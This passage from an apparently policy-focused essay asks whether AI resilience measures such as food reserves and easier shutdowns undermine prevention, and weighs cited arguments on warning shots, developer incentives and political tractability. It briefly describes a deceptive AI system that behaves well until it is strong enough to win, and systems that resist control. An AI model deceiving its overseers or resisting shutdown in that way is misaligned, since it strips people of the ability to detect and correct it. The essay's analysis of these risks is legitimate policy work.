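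A shutdown supported by reserves could also be an unusually clear warning, because the government would have to justify turning off the power by telling the whole country that it had lost control of an AI system, or feared that it had. The company responsible could still call the loss of control a fixable fault, and a false alarm might discredit the people asking for a ban.

These effects could offset each other under the article's own method of estimating risk. Cappelen and colleagues multiply the chances that each of the four routes to survival fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each has a 50% chance of success, the chance of destruction is 6.25%. Suppose reserves make accidents less shocking and cut the chance of a ban from 50% to 40%. The chance of destruction rises to 7.5%. If reserves also make shutdowns easier, raising the chance of detecting and disabling dangerous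 systems from 50% to 60%, the chance of destruction falls to 6%. Nobody knows how large either change would be, but critics who argue that reserves weaken warnings should also account for easier shutdowns.

Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, doubt that accidents would lead to a ban. Companies would call a small accident a glitch, while a very large one might come too late to control the technology. A deceptive system might also behave well until it was strong enough to win, giving no warning. They think it is hard to justify making serious accidents more likely for a ban that may never come. Cappelen and colleagues replied that they support only being ready to act after an accident, not causing accidents or allowing them in the morally relevant sense.

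Sterri and Skjelbred propose instead using the anger of workers who lose their jobs to AI. They acknowledge that in the short run this might mean opposing measures that would help these workers, such as income support, because workers "need to feel the pain". Cappelen and colleagues doubt this would work. They know of no good example of labour unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation, and unrest in one country puts little pressure on another.

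The equivalent argument about shelters would be that people should go without food stores so that fear makes them demand stricter rules. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, objects to the accident strategy because a regulator who deliberately keeps safety rules weak in the hope of a useful accident treats the accident's victims as a mere means to protect others. Refusing to store food in order to keep people afraid would treat the hungry the same way. The objection does not apply to the ordinary argument about priorities, which is that a government should spend the money on preventing the catastrophe instead.

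Vredenburgh also points out that some dangers build up without visible accidents. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks gradually reduced their cash reserves but could still borrow from one another, so small failures never triggered stricter rules. If institutions come to depend on AI in a similar way, backup systems could absorb each small failure and hide the growing weakness. She proposes testing the whole system regularly, as central banks now test whether banks could survive a sudden shock.

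*Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues against waiting for a dramatic warning. It argues that a clear disaster would probably come from a fairly weak system, and that companies could respond that the world needs better AI to defend itself. It cites the Covid-19 pandemic, which did not lead governments to ban the riskiest laboratory work on viruses, though some experts suspected that a laboratory leak had caused it. A warning is useful only if people in government already have a response ready. If that is right, the warning lost when a reserve softened an accident would be less valuable than critics assume.

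The page also said in August 2025 that people had collectively shrugged off the existing warning signs. That now looks too pessimistic. California passed SB 53 the following month and New York passed the RAISE Act in December, though there had been no major AI disaster. Neither law comes close to a ban, but both are evidence that concern can grow without mass casualties.

### Who would feel insured

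In the cost model, an AI developer that ignores most of the harm it could do already takes little care, so a public food reserve would hardly change its behaviour directly. The developer might still cite the reserve in arguments to legislators and investors. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne suggest that AI attracts more money when it seems safe.

Reserves could also make developers more careful by making it easier for a government to turn off their data centres. In the example, reserves lower the evidence of danger needed for a shutdown from 20% to 5%, which gives the company a commercial reason to avoid suspicious behaviour in its systems. The incentive is weaker if a shutdown applies to every company, since a careful developer could then be shut down for a careless rival's mistake.

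It could also tempt companies to hide bad news. Gruetzemacher expects developers to be the first to see signs of a system resisting control, and an employee who reports them might cause the employer to be shut down. Reporting laws and whistleblower protections therefore become more important once a country has reserves. It also helps to separate reporting from blame, as the European code does by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

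Developers' recent conduct suggests that they are willing to make plans, but that competition limits what they commit to. Leading companies have published safety frameworks, and 17 Chinese companies signed safety commitments in December 2024. But RAND found no consistent approach to deciding when a risk requires escalation. A company that is falling behind may take more risks, as people did in the race experiment described earlier.

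Governments would probably feel the most protected, because they would own the reserves and their leaders may have shelters of their own. They also have the most to gain from an easier shutdown. Their conduct so far does not support the fear that they would choose shelters over rules. China, the European Union, California and New York have all written rules for AI developers, while Gruetzemacher could find no state that had acted on the food research. However, those rules are modest, and they do not show what a government would do once its warehouses were full.

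The cost model showed that funders who care about humanity's distant future have more reason than most to cut back on prevention once a refuge works, but so far little preparation exists that could lead them to do so. Gruetzemacher writes that discussion of AI safety has concentrated almost entirely on prevention, partly because many people assume that nobody could manage a loss of control once it had begun. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, similarly found that work on the most advanced systems mostly tries to change what companies build and release. By comparison, they cite an estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation. Moving a small share of AI safety money to reserves would hardly weaken prevention, but losing a few good researchers could, because the field is small.

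Voters are the group least likely to feel protected by a bunker, since most of them would have no place in it. A national food reserve might reassure them if they noticed it, but the experiments on climate policy suggest that any loss of support for prevention would be small. Voters' opinions would matter most after a shutdown. If they had stayed fed and warm through it, they might accept another one, or they might decide that losing control of AI was not so bad.

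### The appeal of an easier measure

Gruetzemacher calls resilience "politically tractable", in contrast to pausing AI or solving the technical problem of making it safe. He may be right. Few legislators oppose stronger power grids, while almost any proposal to slow AI development threatens someone's profits or national ambitions. But because resilience is easier to support, a legislator under pressure to act on AI could vote for backup generators, announce that the problem was being handled, and avoid voting on a slowdown.

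An easy measure is also not necessarily the best use of a campaigner's time. Suppose a campaign to slow AI development has a 2% chance of success and would cut the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. Its average benefit is 0.2 points. If a campaign for reserves has a 50% chance of success and would do as much good as cutting the chance of catastrophe by 0.2 points, its average benefit is 0.1 points. The campaign for reserves is 25 times as likely to succeed but does half as much good on average. These figures are invented and others would reverse the result, but the comparison depends on how much good each campaign would do as well as its chance of success.

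Bernardi and colleagues unintentionally show how preparation can become a reason to limit AI less. They define adaptation as reducing the harm from AI, taking as given which abilities companies develop and how widely these spread. On that definition, adaptation cannot weaken prevention. Yet they also recommend adaptation because it could let developers release models more openly. Without it, they say, the main way to avoid unacceptable harm from open release is to restrict such release. The planners of the New Orleans levees similarly counted new housing as a benefit of the levees.

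They accept this because restrictions will become harder to enforce anyway. They cite estimates that training a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020 and about a tenth of that two years later. If small groups will eventually be able to build dangerous systems, no law on large companies can be enough, and preparation is the only lasting protection. This is a good argument for preparing, but a weak one for relaxing the rules on the companies that build the most powerful systems first, because strict rules for them would give everyone else more time to prepare.

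Gruetzemacher's recommendations are also harder to carry out than the word "tractable" suggests. He accepts that regulating equipment that could help an AI system make a biological weapon is politically difficult. He also warns that measures designed against human attackers would not be good enough against an AI system, and that it would be unacceptable for legislators to settle for them. But a law to harden the grid against ordinary hackers would be much easier to pass and pay for, and would look almost the same to voters.
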